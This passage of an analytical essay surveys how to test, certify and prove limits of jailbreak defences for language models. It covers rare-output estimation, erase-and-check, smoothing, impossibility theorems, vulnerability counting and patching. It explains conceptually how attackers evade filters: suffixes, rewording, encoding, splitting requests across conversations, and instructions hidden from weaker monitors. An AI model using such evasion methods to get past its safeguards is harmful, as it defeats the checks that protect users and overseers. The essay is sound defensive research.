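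Searching gave better estimates in the experiments, but Wu and Hilton describe a case where it would fail. A cryptographic hash is a function for which nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a particular output. If a model computed one, no feasible search would find an input that triggers a particular output, but anyone could still estimate that output's probability by treating the hash as random.

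Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that for the rarest tokens the search methods often find no trigger and return an estimate of exactly zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted their estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not know. Parulekar and Liu's own method approaches the rare event in stages. If one in ten of the remaining activations passes each of nine increasingly strict thresholds, the probability of passing all nine is one in a billion, but each stage only requires estimating a probability of one in ten. Their estimates were often more accurate than those from recombined activations, which tend to be too high, though a cautious tester might still prefer overestimates. Their experiments used small transformers of at most four layers, so it is unclear whether such methods would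 work on a commercial model that writes long answers.

A developer could also predict how a new model will behave from the results of models already tested. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, did this with 79 models and 2,622 prompts from a collection of jailbreaks. They compared a new model's answers to a few of these prompts with the answers of models whose jailbreak success rates they already knew. With 50 prompts, they could pick out the most susceptible quarter of models with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.25. Counting how many of the 50 prompts had worked provided most of the information, and the comparison with other models mattered mainly when they used ten prompts or fewer. This could let developers run routine tests with far fewer prompts, but it predicts only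 the success rate on a fixed list of prompts.

### A filter with a guarantee

For one kind of attack, Kumar and colleagues can do without sampling the attacks at all. Their defence, erase-and-check, stands in front of the model and uses a filter that labels text as harmful or safe. Suppose the filter recognises a forbidden request P, and an attacker appends a string α of up to 20 tokens that makes the filter miss it. Erase-and-check then works as follows:

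1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter on the rest.
3. Repeat until 20 tokens are gone.
4. Reject the prompt if the filter flagged any version.

If α has 12 tokens, the version with 12 tokens erased is P itself, which the filter flags. It makes no difference what the 12 tokens were, so this short argument deals with all 10^60 strings of that length. More generally, if P comes from some set of harmful requests and d is the largest number of tokens erased, then for every α of at most d tokens

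P(erase-and-check rejects P + α) ≥ P(filter flags P)

To obtain the guarantee, the developer only has to test the filter on harmful requests that nobody has tampered with. Llama 2, used as the filter, flagged 92% of 520 such requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that the researchers had trained for the task, flagged all 120 in its test. These rates are lower bounds on the share of harmful requests the filter would flag if an attacker added any suffix of up to d tokens, including suffixes that nobody has thought of yet.

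The guarantee covers only the filter's verdict, and only for requests like those in the test. It does not cover a request that the filter misses even without a suffix, a suffix longer than d tokens, or rewording. When Said and Sani put a request into the past tense, they replaced words instead of adding them, so erasing tokens cannot restore the original.

Erasing words can also make a harmless prompt look dangerous. For example, "How do I build a bomb shelter?" becomes a question about building a bomb when the last word is erased. Even so, both filters let through at least 97% of harmless prompts in the tests with suffixes.

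The number of shortened versions the filter must check depends on where the attacker may place the extra tokens. The table shows this number for a prompt of 100 tokens.

| Position of the added tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 at the end | 20 |
| One block of up to 20, anywhere | 1,810 |
| Exactly 3, scattered anywhere | 161,700 |
| Exactly 20, scattered anywhere | about 5 × 10^20 |

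When an attacker's tokens may be scattered through a prompt, the defence must try erasing every possible subset of tokens, because any of them could be the attacker's additions. With the fast DistilBERT filter, Kumar and colleagues measured an average of 0.32 seconds per prompt when erasing up to two scattered tokens, 4.59 seconds for up to four and 28.11 seconds for up to six. They also tried a faster variant for suffixes that checks a random 30% of the shortened versions. It detected more than 90% of the attacks in their tests, but it can't guarantee detection because it may skip the version that contains only the original harmful prompt.

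Other certified defences rely on randomised smoothing. They make random changes to several copies of a prompt and combine the model's responses, on the theory that the changes will disable a finely tuned attack string but not an ordinary request. The certificate for SmoothLLM, an early defence of this type, assumes that an attack always fails once at least k characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) examined two kinds of attack and found that their success rate declined exponentially as more characters changed, rather than dropping abruptly to zero. It proposes assuming instead that attacks fail with a probability of at least 1 − ε. This is more realistic, but a developer would have to estimate ε from known attacks, and a new attack might be less sensitive to changes.

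The defence in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the success rate of one type of automated attack on Llama-3 from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests. The 1.2% was measured only on those attacks, while the paper's mathematical guarantee covers any attack that changes no more than a limited number of tokens. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of smoothing defences in general and reports that its own version also withstood adaptive attacks. As with erase-and-check, the mathematics assumes some limit on what the attacker does to the prompt, and real attackers do not have to stay within it.

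### Proofs about the model itself

Erase-and-check treats its filter as a black box. Formal verification of a model would start from the weights and prove that every input in some set leads to an acceptable output. One technique, interval bound propagation, works out the lowest and highest value each number inside the network can take, and carries these ranges from layer to layer.

The calculated ranges become too wide. If two numbers in a network both equal x, and x lies between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but a calculation that uses only their ranges puts the difference anywhere between −1 and 1. In a deep network, this extra width can build up until the final range no longer excludes anything.

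Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models*, judged that methods which take the weights as input "will not work well in practice" for language models, which commonly have more than 10 billion weights. They recommended black-box methods instead. They added that most existing techniques were made for networks that always give the same output for the same input. The certified defences described above prove something about a procedure around a model, so they can be used with models as large as Llama 2 or Llama-3, but they do not show that verification of the weights has reached models of that size. Parulekar and Liu's experiments used four-layer transformers, and sought only estimates, which are easier to obtain than proofs. Understanding a model's internals might allow shorter proofs, but that would require progress in interpretability.

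### Writing down what counts as harm

Even a fast verifier would need an exact written specification, S, of unacceptable outputs. For an online shop, a programmer can write "the quantity must not be negative", but it is much harder to write a rule that covers all instructions for making a poison and nothing else.

For their forecasts, Jones and colleagues measured the probability that a model would produce one specific sentence, but this measure leaves out the same instructions in a different word order. They therefore also searched whole answers for a keyword, though a safety warning may contain the keyword too.

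Helm and colleagues compared two ways of judging whether a jailbreak had succeeded. One counted any reply of at least ten characters as a success unless it contained one of 30 refusal phrases, and the other used a language model as the judge. The language model counted fewer successes, but the two methods largely agreed on which models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.86. A rough specification of harmful output may therefore be good enough for ranking models, but it isn't good enough for proving that harmful outputs never occur, because the proof depends on exactly which outputs count as harmful.

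Wu and Hilton suggest using a model's verdict as the specification. To define "writes buggy code", one could ask GPT-4 whether the code contains bugs and treat it as buggy whenever GPT-4 answers yes. This definition is precise, but a proof would only cover GPT-4's verdicts, so it could hold for a model that writes buggy code that GPT-4 fails to flag. The verifier would also have to reason about the weights of both models.

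Some harms depend on facts that are not in the output. A script that tries a list of passwords is a security check if a charity's administrator runs it on the charity's own website, and an attack if a stranger does. A rule based only on the script must allow both uses or forbid both. Exact rules are easier to write for actions than for text. "Never change the firewall without a person's approval" is precise enough to check, because the software that controls the firewall can record whether somebody approved the change.

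## Proofs that some defences must fail

A mathematical proof could show that a perfect safeguard is impossible, but only for the models and defences that meet its assumptions. A long record of broken safeguards cannot show this, because somebody may still invent a perfect one. Researchers have published several impossibility proofs since 2023, and their assumptions differ so much that each proof has to be examined separately.

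### Behaviour that training makes rare

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, consider a static model that its developer has trained to behave well. They score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some behaviour, such as politeness, and treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

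The theorem treats the model as a mixture of a badly behaved component, P₋, and a well-behaved one, P₊, where α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. Safety training makes α small, but the theorem assumes that it stays above zero. It also assumes that P₋ behaves badly after every prompt, meaning that the average score of its next sentence never exceeds some negative number γ. Finally, it assumes that the two components remain distinguishable, so that in text drawn from P₋, each further sentence is more probable under P₋ than under P₊, by a factor whose logarithm averages more than β.

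Under these assumptions, for every ε above zero there is a prompt of about

n = (1/β) · (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences after which the model's average score is below γ + ε. The model then behaves almost as badly as P₋ alone would.

The proof uses Bayes' rule. After a prompt s, the odds that the text comes from P₋ and not from P₊ are

α/(1 − α) · P₋(s)/P₊(s)

A small α lowers these odds only at the start. Each sentence typical of P₋ then multiplies them by roughly e^β, so a long enough prompt can offset any α above zero, however small.

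Wolf and colleagues estimate from experiments on Llama models that ln(1/α) could lie between 18 and 30, and β between 5 and 20. If ln(1/α) is 18, the bad component has a weight of about 1.5 in 100 million. With β = 5 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives (18 + 4.6 + 1.4)/5 = 4.8, so five sentences are enough. If better training raised ln(1/α) to 30, α would be about 160,000 times smaller. The formula would then give 7.2, and the attacker would need eight sentences instead of five.

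Other precautions also lengthen the attack without preventing it. If the developer samples 1,000 answers and shows only the best-behaved one, the bound grows by ln(1,000)/β, or 1.4 sentences in this example. Under some further assumptions, protective instructions at the start of the prompt lengthen the attack roughly in proportion to their length.

It is harder to say whether real models meet the assumption about mixtures. The theorem requires bad behaviour that tends to continue once it has begun, and a model can give every sentence some probability without meeting this requirement. Suppose a model ignores its prompt, and each sentence it produces independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being bad. No prompt makes bad sentences more likely. The theorem does not apply because this model has no bad component of fixed weight. The probability of ten bad sentences in a row is 10^−60, and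 the probability that every sentence is bad keeps falling as the text gets longer.

Real models do adapt to what is already in their context, so the assumption is plausible. It is hard to test directly because nobody can extract P₋ from a model, so Wolf and colleagues substituted copies of Llama 2 that they had fine-tuned to behave badly. Prompts built with their method made the ordinary chat version behave badly after about three sentences, roughly as the theory predicted, and protective instructions delayed this by about one sentence. However, they tested only disagreeableness and hostility to immigration. A model that readily adopts an attitude may still have no component that gives accurate instructions for a complicated crime. The theory also covers only how bad the next sentence is, so it does not establish that a prompt could elicit a long and correct set of instructions.

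The theorem does not cover a model from which the developer has removed a behaviour altogether, filters outside the model, or methods that adjust a model's activations while it runs. Wolf and colleagues estimated a β about five times larger for the chat model than for the version without safety training. Since β divides the whole formula for prompt length, they conjecture that safety training could make a behaviour rarer but also shorten the prompt that brings it back.

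### Judging a text by its meaning

A developer who cannot rely on the model's own behaviour can add a filter that judges what the model writes. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, ask whether such a filter could be free of errors. They distinguish rules about form, such as a ban on a list of slurs, from rules about meaning, such as a ban on programs that damage a computer. Software can easily check a text against a list. For the meaning of programs, the paper relies on Rice's theorem, a classic result in the theory of computation:

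If some programs behave in a given way and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it behaves that way.

A program that runs another program, Q, and then deletes all the user's files does damage only if Q finishes. A filter that correctly judged every program of this kind would therefore determine whether any given Q ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every program.

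The theorem is about idealised computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues concede that it "does not technically apply" to real ones. A computer with n bits of memory can be in only 2^n states, and a program that returns to an earlier state without new input will repeat itself forever. Simulating the program for long enough therefore always gives an answer, but this can take far too long to be practical, because even 300 bits of memory allow about 2 × 10^90 states.

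Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, find the same contrast for agents that combine a fixed language model with a general-purpose computer. No algorithm can decide in general whether such an agent will run a program equivalent to some dangerous one. With limits on context, values and running time, the question becomes decidable but PSPACE-complete. It is therefore among the hardest problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast general method for them. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) likewise concludes that checking a fixed, finite system is possible in principle but intractable in the worst case.

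These results concern methods that must work for every program. Many programs are easy to judge. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) warns against concluding from undecidability that no particular program can be proved safe. Mathematicians prove individual theorems even though no algorithm can decide which statements are provable. Similarly, a filter could accept only programs that come with a proof of safety, though it would reject many harmless ones.

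Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, consider a model that can produce any finite text. They prove that a filter can block every forbidden text and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm decides which texts are forbidden. Such an algorithm could serve as the filter, and a perfect filter would provide such an algorithm. Where no such algorithm exists, every filter misjudges infinitely many texts, though a filter may still be good enough if it rarely makes mistakes.

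A filter can make infinitely many mistakes and still err rarely. Suppose it gave the right verdict on every text of up to a million words and erred only on longer ones. It would make infinitely many mistakes, but users of a model that never wrote more than a million words would not encounter any. The theorem therefore sets no minimum for the average error rate. Amer and colleagues recommend that a rule about meaning state how many errors it tolerates, for what kind of use and against what kind of attacker. They also identify cases where perfect enforcement is still possible, including when outputs have limited length and when a monitor can observe and stop every action a program takes.

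Their result for outputs of limited length seems to contradict another theorem by Glukhov and colleagues, which concerns exactly such outputs. Let T be the set of all texts of up to n tokens, and A the set that the filter permits. Assume that the model can apply any reversible code to its answer if the user asks for it. Assume also that an encoded text is forbidden whenever the original is forbidden and the recipient can decode it. If the filter can't know which codes the user can decode, then

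A = ∅ or A = T

The filter must block everything or permit everything. Suppose it permitted some texts and blocked others. Some code would then turn a blocked text into a permitted one. Because the user might know this code, the filter would have to block the permitted text as well, which is a contradiction. Amer and colleagues avoid this result by treating the forbidden texts as a fixed set, regardless of what the recipient can decode.

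The theorem allows arbitrary codes, including useless ones. For example, a code book that turns one weather report into a recipe for poison already contains the recipe, so its owner does not need the model. With ordinary encryption, users can choose a key without knowing the answer in advance, but the result usually looks scrambled, and a filter can reject scrambled text. The theorem also assumes that the filter checks only the model's output. If the filter reads the request too, it may find the instruction to encode the answer, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not cover this case.

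They expect another weakness to affect even filters that read both. A user can request permitted pieces of a forbidden text in separate conversations and then put them together, so a filter that judges one conversation at a time never receives the whole text. Ransomware, for example, is software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, and many of its parts are ordinary functions that a model may reasonably write. In the extreme case, a model that may only answer "yes" or "no" could still reveal a forbidden text one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 questions.

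An attacker who uses this method has to know S and how to obtain the pieces. Every text consists of letters, for example, but a model that lists the alphabet teaches nothing to someone who does not already know how to arrange the letters. Monitoring across conversations could also expose the plan. Franco and Gershenson find a similar problem with groups of agents, where each agent can be provably safe by itself while the group behaves unsafely.

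### Filters with less computing power than the model

A filter has to check every request, so developers usually make it smaller and faster than the model it protects. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes the resulting gap in computing power as a weak spot that attackers can exploit. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove the underlying theorem in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*.

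Their proof uses time-lock puzzles. A person can create such a puzzle quickly, but anyone else needs a set amount of computing time to solve it. The standard version asks for

r^(2^t) mod n

which is the remainder when r, squared t times in succession, is divided by n. Here n is the product of two prime numbers that only the puzzle's creator knows. Take n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10. Most people would have to square ten times, keeping only the remainder after each step: 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16. The creator knows that 77 = 7 × 11 and can use a shortcut. The exponent 2^10 is 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, so the answer is 2^4 = 16. With very large primes and a very large t, the shortcut remains quick. Cryptographers assume that nobody else can avoid the successive squarings or speed them up by using more processors.

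Let G be a source of varied, innocent prompts. The theorem states that there are a model M′ and a source G′ of prompts that make M′ produce harmful output, such that for every filter F that runs much faster than M′

P(F rejects a prompt from G′) ≈ P(F rejects a prompt from G)

If the filter lets 99% of innocent prompts through, it also lets through about 99% of the harmful ones.

Each prompt from G′ looks like an ordinary prompt from G but conceals a harmful instruction that nobody can read without solving a time-lock puzzle. The model M′ has enough time to solve the puzzle and then follows the instruction, but a faster filter cannot solve it in time and so cannot distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one. This does not contradict the guarantee for erase-and-check, which applies only if the original harmful request is still readable inside the prompt.

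The theorem is that such a model exists. Ball and colleagues constructed M′ to search for hidden puzzles and obey them, and they call its behaviour contrived. They have therefore shown that no general method can produce a fast, reliable filter for every possible model, but not that any model now in use lacks such a filter. Quanta Magazine's "always" overstates the result.

Ball and colleagues reply that the developer they consider does not trust the model and can only send it prompts, and so cannot be sure that it is not something like M′. They also point out that weaknesses that look artificial on paper have turned out to be real, as in 2016, when thieves used one to steal more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. These are good reasons for caution about models that nobody can inspect, but a company that trained its own model and can examine its internals is in a better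 position.

A developer could also let the filter run for as long as the model. Ball and colleagues object that one might then use the filter in place of the model, and that the filter itself would have to be made safe. These objections are about cost and trust, so the theorem would not apply to a company willing to pay for a second large model. Two further theorems cover all filters that run in polynomial time (time that grows at most as a fixed power of the input's length), including slower ones. But they assume that the model cooperates with the attacker using a cryptographic key, as it might if somebody had built in a back door.

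Ball and colleagues prove that harmful answers can be indistinguishable from harmless ones, even to an output filter that runs for longer than the model. The proof again relies on an artificial definition of harm, under which an answer is harmful because of a hidden puzzle that no efficient filter can solve. They accept that building an output filter is trivial when harm is easy to recognise. The result is therefore more relevant to a long business plan that subtly disadvantages certain customers than to a plainly written recipe for explosives.

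All these theorems concern filters outside the model. They do not cover probes, which read the model's activations.

Measurements on real models are consistent with a limit but cannot prove one. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) tested filters with budgets of up to 16 queries. The share of harmful answers fell as the budget grew, then levelled off above zero for every model. The paper interprets this as evidence of a floor, but a better filter might reach a lower level. A judge that sometimes labels harmless answers as harmful would also keep the measured share above zero, even if the filter blocked every harmful answer.

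### Rewriting prompts without changing the harmless ones

Some defences rewrite a suspicious prompt instead of rejecting it. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, call such a defence a wrapper and write D(x) for the version of the prompt x that reaches the model. A function f(x) measures how far the model's response to x departs from the intended behaviour, and x is safe if f(x) is below a threshold τ. They consider three desirable properties:

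- Continuity: similar prompts have similar rewritten versions.
- Usefulness: D(x) = x for every safe prompt x.
- Completeness: f(D(x)) < τ for every prompt x.

The theorem is that no wrapper can have all three properties if f is continuous and the prompts form a connected space (one without gaps) that contains both safe and unsafe prompts.

Suppose the prompts are the points on a line from 0 to 1, with f(x) = x and τ = 0.5, so a prompt is safe if its score is below 0.5. A useful wrapper leaves safe prompts such as 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. If it is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, but 0.5 is not safe. The general proof extends this argument to other connected spaces.

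However, the failure may be very small. On the same line, suppose the wrapper replaces every x above 0.5 with 1 − x, so that 0.8 becomes 0.2. This wrapper is continuous, leaves all safe prompts unchanged and makes every unsafe prompt safe except 0.5. The basic theorem guarantees a failure only exactly at the threshold. Bhatt and colleagues note that if the model's behaviour at the threshold is harmless, the theorem is true but does not matter in practice.

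To prove that some prompts remain strictly above the threshold, they need a further condition. Let z be a prompt at the threshold that the wrapper leaves unchanged. Another prompt x certainly remains unsafe if

f(x) > τ + ℓ · (K + 1) · d(x, z)

where d is the distance between two prompts, K limits how much the wrapper can stretch distances, and ℓ is the fastest rate at which the score changes between a prompt and its rewritten version. In other words, the score must rise more steeply near z than the wrapper can lower it. In the example of the line, K and ℓ are both 1, so the slope would have to exceed 2, but it is only 1. For Llama-3-8B, Bhatt and colleagues estimate a slope of about 5 against a required 2. They based this on a two-dimensional map of prompts and on a hypothetical wrapper.

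The assumption of a space without gaps is a larger problem, because real prompts are sequences of separate tokens. The paper itself gives a counterexample with two prompts, one safe and one unsafe. A wrapper that replaces the unsafe prompt with the safe one has all three properties. For finite sets of prompts, Bhatt and colleagues prove instead that a useful and complete wrapper must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. They acknowledge that this is how such a defence works. They also argue that scores for finitely many prompts can be extended to a continuous space where the main theorem holds. But the point at the threshold may not correspond to any text a person could type.

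Their experiments suggest that the theorem's conclusion depends heavily on the wrapper being continuous. They mapped the responses of GPT-3.5 Turbo on a grid, in which 66 of the 82 filled cells were unsafe, and simulated wrappers that moved prompts across the grid in jumps. 55 cells remained unsafe with jumps of at most one cell, and none did with jumps of up to eight. These wrappers are not continuous, so their success does not contradict the theorem. The researchers also simulated a smooth wrapper that moved prompts almost sideways, with little movement towards safety. The theorem predicted that at least three particular cells would remain unsafe under this wrapper, and all three did, while 65 others were also unsafe. The simulations only moved points on the grid and did not test rewritten text on the model.

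Bhatt and colleagues' theorem covers few of the defences that companies use. It excludes safety training, changes to a model's architecture, discontinuous filters such as blocklists, filters on outputs, ensembles of several defences and human review. It also excludes systems that may reject or redirect harmless prompts, as Fable 5's classifiers do. A computer program checked the proofs, which makes a logical error unlikely, but it cannot show that the assumptions describe real prompts.

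*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same space and have no enforced separation between them. This puts the difficulty that David C described in mathematical form. The result would not apply to a system that enforces such a separation.

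### From a bad input to serious harm

In May 2026, Apostol Vassilev of NIST published a proof, based on Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that no finite set of guardrails withstands every possible prompt. In the notation used earlier, this means that V*, the set of user messages that get unacceptable output past every safeguard, is never empty. According to NIST, the proof does not give attackers a way to find such a message. Vassilev wants developers to keep searching for weaknesses and updating their guardrails until "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources".

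A bad input can exist and still be too expensive to find. If each attempt costs an attacker c dollars and succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the first success costs c/p dollars on average. At one cent per attempt and a probability of one in 10,000, that is $100. At a probability of one in a trillion, it is $10 billion. V* contains at least one message in both cases, but an ordinary criminal could afford to find it only in the first. Real attackers can learn from their failures, which lowers the cost. They can also share what they find, so an attack that was expensive to discover may cost the next attacker almost nothing. Vassilev notes that an exploit discovered in one company's system soon appears in attacks on others with the same weakness.

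The theorems differ in how much they imply about the difficulty of finding bad inputs. Wolf and colleagues construct their prompts from a badly behaved component of the model, and their experiments suggest that a fine-tuned copy of the model can stand in for that component. For Llama 2, then, bad inputs were fairly easy to find. Ball and colleagues' harmful prompts are also quick to generate, but they work on a model built to obey them. Rice's theorem doesn't show where a particular filter will fail, and a point at the threshold in Bhatt and colleagues' space may not correspond to a prompt.

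A known attack may still do little damage, which was Anthropic's view of the Amazon researchers' bypass of Fable 5. In Bhatt and colleagues' tests, GPT-5-mini's worst score was exactly 0.5, so no response counted as unsafe at a threshold of 0.5 and the theorem did not apply. At a threshold of 0.3, half of the same model's 14 filled cells counted as unsafe.

How much a success matters also depends on what the attacker obtains. A company might tolerate one insulting reply in every 10,000 attempts to provoke one. If the reply were a working method for making a dangerous pathogen, a single success could be too many, even if it took the attacker years. Stricter filters can also cause harm. Amer and colleagues point out that a filter that blocks permitted text may withhold a warning or remedy somebody needs.

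## Whether patches leave fewer vulnerabilities to find

Developers who cannot find every vulnerability before release have to patch the ones that turn up later. In conventional software security, people disagree about how much patching helps in the long run. A product becomes safer with age if its vulnerabilities are sparse, because each patch makes the next vulnerability noticeably harder to find. If they are dense, patching hardly reduces the number left to find.

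Suppose a product has N vulnerabilities, and an attacker finds each of them at an average rate of λ per hour of work. After the developer has patched k of them, the attacker's average wait for the next discovery is

T(k) = 1 / ((N − k) · λ)

Patching 40 vulnerabilities makes the next search five times as long if the model started with 50, but less than 1% longer if it started with 5,000.

The formula assumes that all vulnerabilities are equally easy to find, and that a patch removes exactly one of them and adds none. All three assumptions may be false for language models, so whether patches leave fewer vulnerabilities to find depends on more than N.

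### Estimating the total from two searches

To estimate how many fish live in a lake, ecologists mark a first catch, release it, and count the marked fish in a second catch. The same method can give an estimate of N if two teams search a product independently. Say the first team finds 20 flaws and the second finds 25, of which 10 were also on the first team's list. The first team thus found 40% of the second team's flaws. If it also found about 40% of all flaws, its 20 imply a total of about 50. In general, for teams that find a and b flaws with m in common,

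N ≈ a · b / m

With only one flaw in common, the estimate rises to 500. This estimate is much less certain, because one more shared flaw would halve it to 250, and with no shared flaws the formula gives no finite answer.

The estimate can be far too low if some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose a product has 50 easy flaws and 1,000 hard ones. Two teams with limited time may find only easy ones, with 10 found by both, and conclude that the product has 50 flaws. Teams with different specialities overestimate the total, because each finds flaws the other misses and the overlap is small. Both teams must also search the same version. If the developer patches the first team's findings before the second team starts, the overlap will be zero even if few flaws remain.

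The teams also have to agree on when they have found the same flaw. In conventional software, two reports that trace back to the same faulty line describe one flaw. A language model has no such line, so they have to decide whether to count individual prompts, methods of attack or underlying weaknesses.

The tests behind *AI Security Leaderboard*, by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, show how much depends on that decision. The testers assembled attacks from 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from public sources. These blocks allow more than 100 million combinations. The testers ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by experts against each of four leading models. On Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations and 385 of the experts' were universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), gives a total of 448 "distinct"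 jailbreaks, the sum of those two figures. Either the two searches had no combination in common or FAR.AI added the figures without checking for overlap. The overlap method is of little use here because two samples this small, drawn from 100 million combinations, would rarely overlap.

The random search allows a more direct estimate. If its 1,000 combinations were representative, about 6% of all combinations, or more than six million, are universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. The search found 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which would imply nearly two million. No developer could block these one at a time. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. By the rule of three, this puts the share below about 0.3% for each of those models, which could still mean as many as 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

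The vulnerabilities may be few if one counts weak points instead of combinations. Random and expert attacks tended to succeed most often against the same models and in the same areas of misuse. Across the ten pairings of Grok or Gemini with an area of misuse, their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. FAR.AI concludes that the experts exploited the same weak points more effectively rather than finding different ones. However, both searches used the same building blocks, so they were not independent, and a team with other methods might find other weaknesses.

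### What a patch removes

A patch that blocks only one prompt makes almost no difference if millions of others still work. FAR.AI's testers adapted published attacks instead of copying them because they expected providers to have patched the exact published versions. Many of the adapted attacks worked on Grok and Gemini, so patching only the published versions would have left the underlying weakness in place.

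A patch can also protect one area without protecting others. With expert guidance, the testers found ten universal jailbreaks for biological misuse on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four areas (chemical, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber misuse), they found about as many on the newer model, or more. The two versions may differ in many ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of a patch, but it provides no evidence that fixing the biological jailbreaks reduced the number in other areas.

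Counts of known attacks can fall much faster. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that the security company 0DIN counted 130 working jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum, because Anthropic suspended access before 0DIN had finished testing. 0DIN already knew all 11 jailbreaks, so the count measures how many old attacks still worked, not how hard it would be to find a new one. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks on Opus 4.8, but this need not conflict with 0DIN's count, because many working jailbreaks may be too narrow or unreliable to qualify as universal.

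### Forty times the effort

The time needed to find an attack is a more direct test of whether vulnerabilities are running out than the number of known attacks is. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. For biological misuse, the experts broke the earlier system in 10 minutes using a publicly known vulnerability. The later one took more than seven hours and required a new attack. By the time of the report, the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

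Search time can increase fortyfold while almost all of the vulnerabilities remain, if the developer removes the easy ones first. Under the formula for T(k), the same increase would mean that 39 out of every 40 had gone. Suppose experts find each of a system's 10 easy vulnerabilities at a rate of 0.6 per hour, and each of its 1,000 hard ones at a rate of one per 7,000 hours. The first discovery takes about 10 minutes on average. Once the developer has patched the 10 easy ones, the next takes seven hours on average, although 99% of the vulnerabilities are still there. Patching 10 of the hard ones would add only about four minutes.

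So search time could rise sharply after the first patches whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. To find out which they are, someone would have to keep patching and searching the same system and see whether the search time kept rising or levelled off. The institute compared two different systems and evaluated each once.

A third explanation is that developers added safeguards. UK AISI credits the progress to new layers of protection, such as safety training and real-time monitoring, and to more work on finding and quickly fixing universal jailbreaks. It does not say how much each contributed. A new filter that stopped 39 out of 40 attacks would lengthen the search about as much as patching 39 of a model's 40 vulnerabilities. But all 40 would remain in the model, and an attacker who got around the filter could use them again.

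*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about the institute's work, supports this explanation with times for a single model. The experts took about five hours to jailbreak it for biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. If earlier patches had used up a common stock of vulnerabilities, the other harms should have become harder to reach too. Davies attributes the gap to companies' investment in protecting against a narrow set of requests. Companies also differ in how much they invest, and the latest models from different providers took from about 30 minutes to five hours to jailbreak.

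Models have not become much more robust just by becoming more capable. In a public competition that UK AISI ran with Gray Swan, models' scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). Greater capability can even help attackers. The institute warns that a model may understand messages that a weaker monitoring model does not. Ball and colleagues' proof relies on this kind of gap between a model and its filter. A developer who improves the model but not its monitor may therefore add vulnerabilities while patching others.

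The time an expert needs also depends on the expert. Davies calls it "a pretty rough metric" and says that his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time defences have improved. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In the formula, better tools raise λ. If λ rises tenfold while the number of remaining vulnerabilities falls to a tenth, the search takes as long as before, so a developer could remove most vulnerabilities and see no improvement in the results.

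FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, where its search failed, it estimates a cost above $14,200. These figures apply to FAR.AI's random search, which excluded attacks that adjust to the target's responses, so an attacker with a better method might pay less.

### Learning from a single example

A patch would do more to reduce the supply if it blocked a whole family of attacks. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how much a developer can learn from one successful attack. They placed an input filter based on Llama Guard 2 in front of three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, and attacked them with six published jailbreak strategies. Their most effective response had four steps:

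1. Collect one successful example of each strategy.
2. Have a language model write up to 1,000 imitations of each, aimed at different forbidden requests.
3. Train the filter on the examples and imitations, along with harmless requests from real conversations.
4. Adjust the filter's threshold to keep its overall refusal rate the same.

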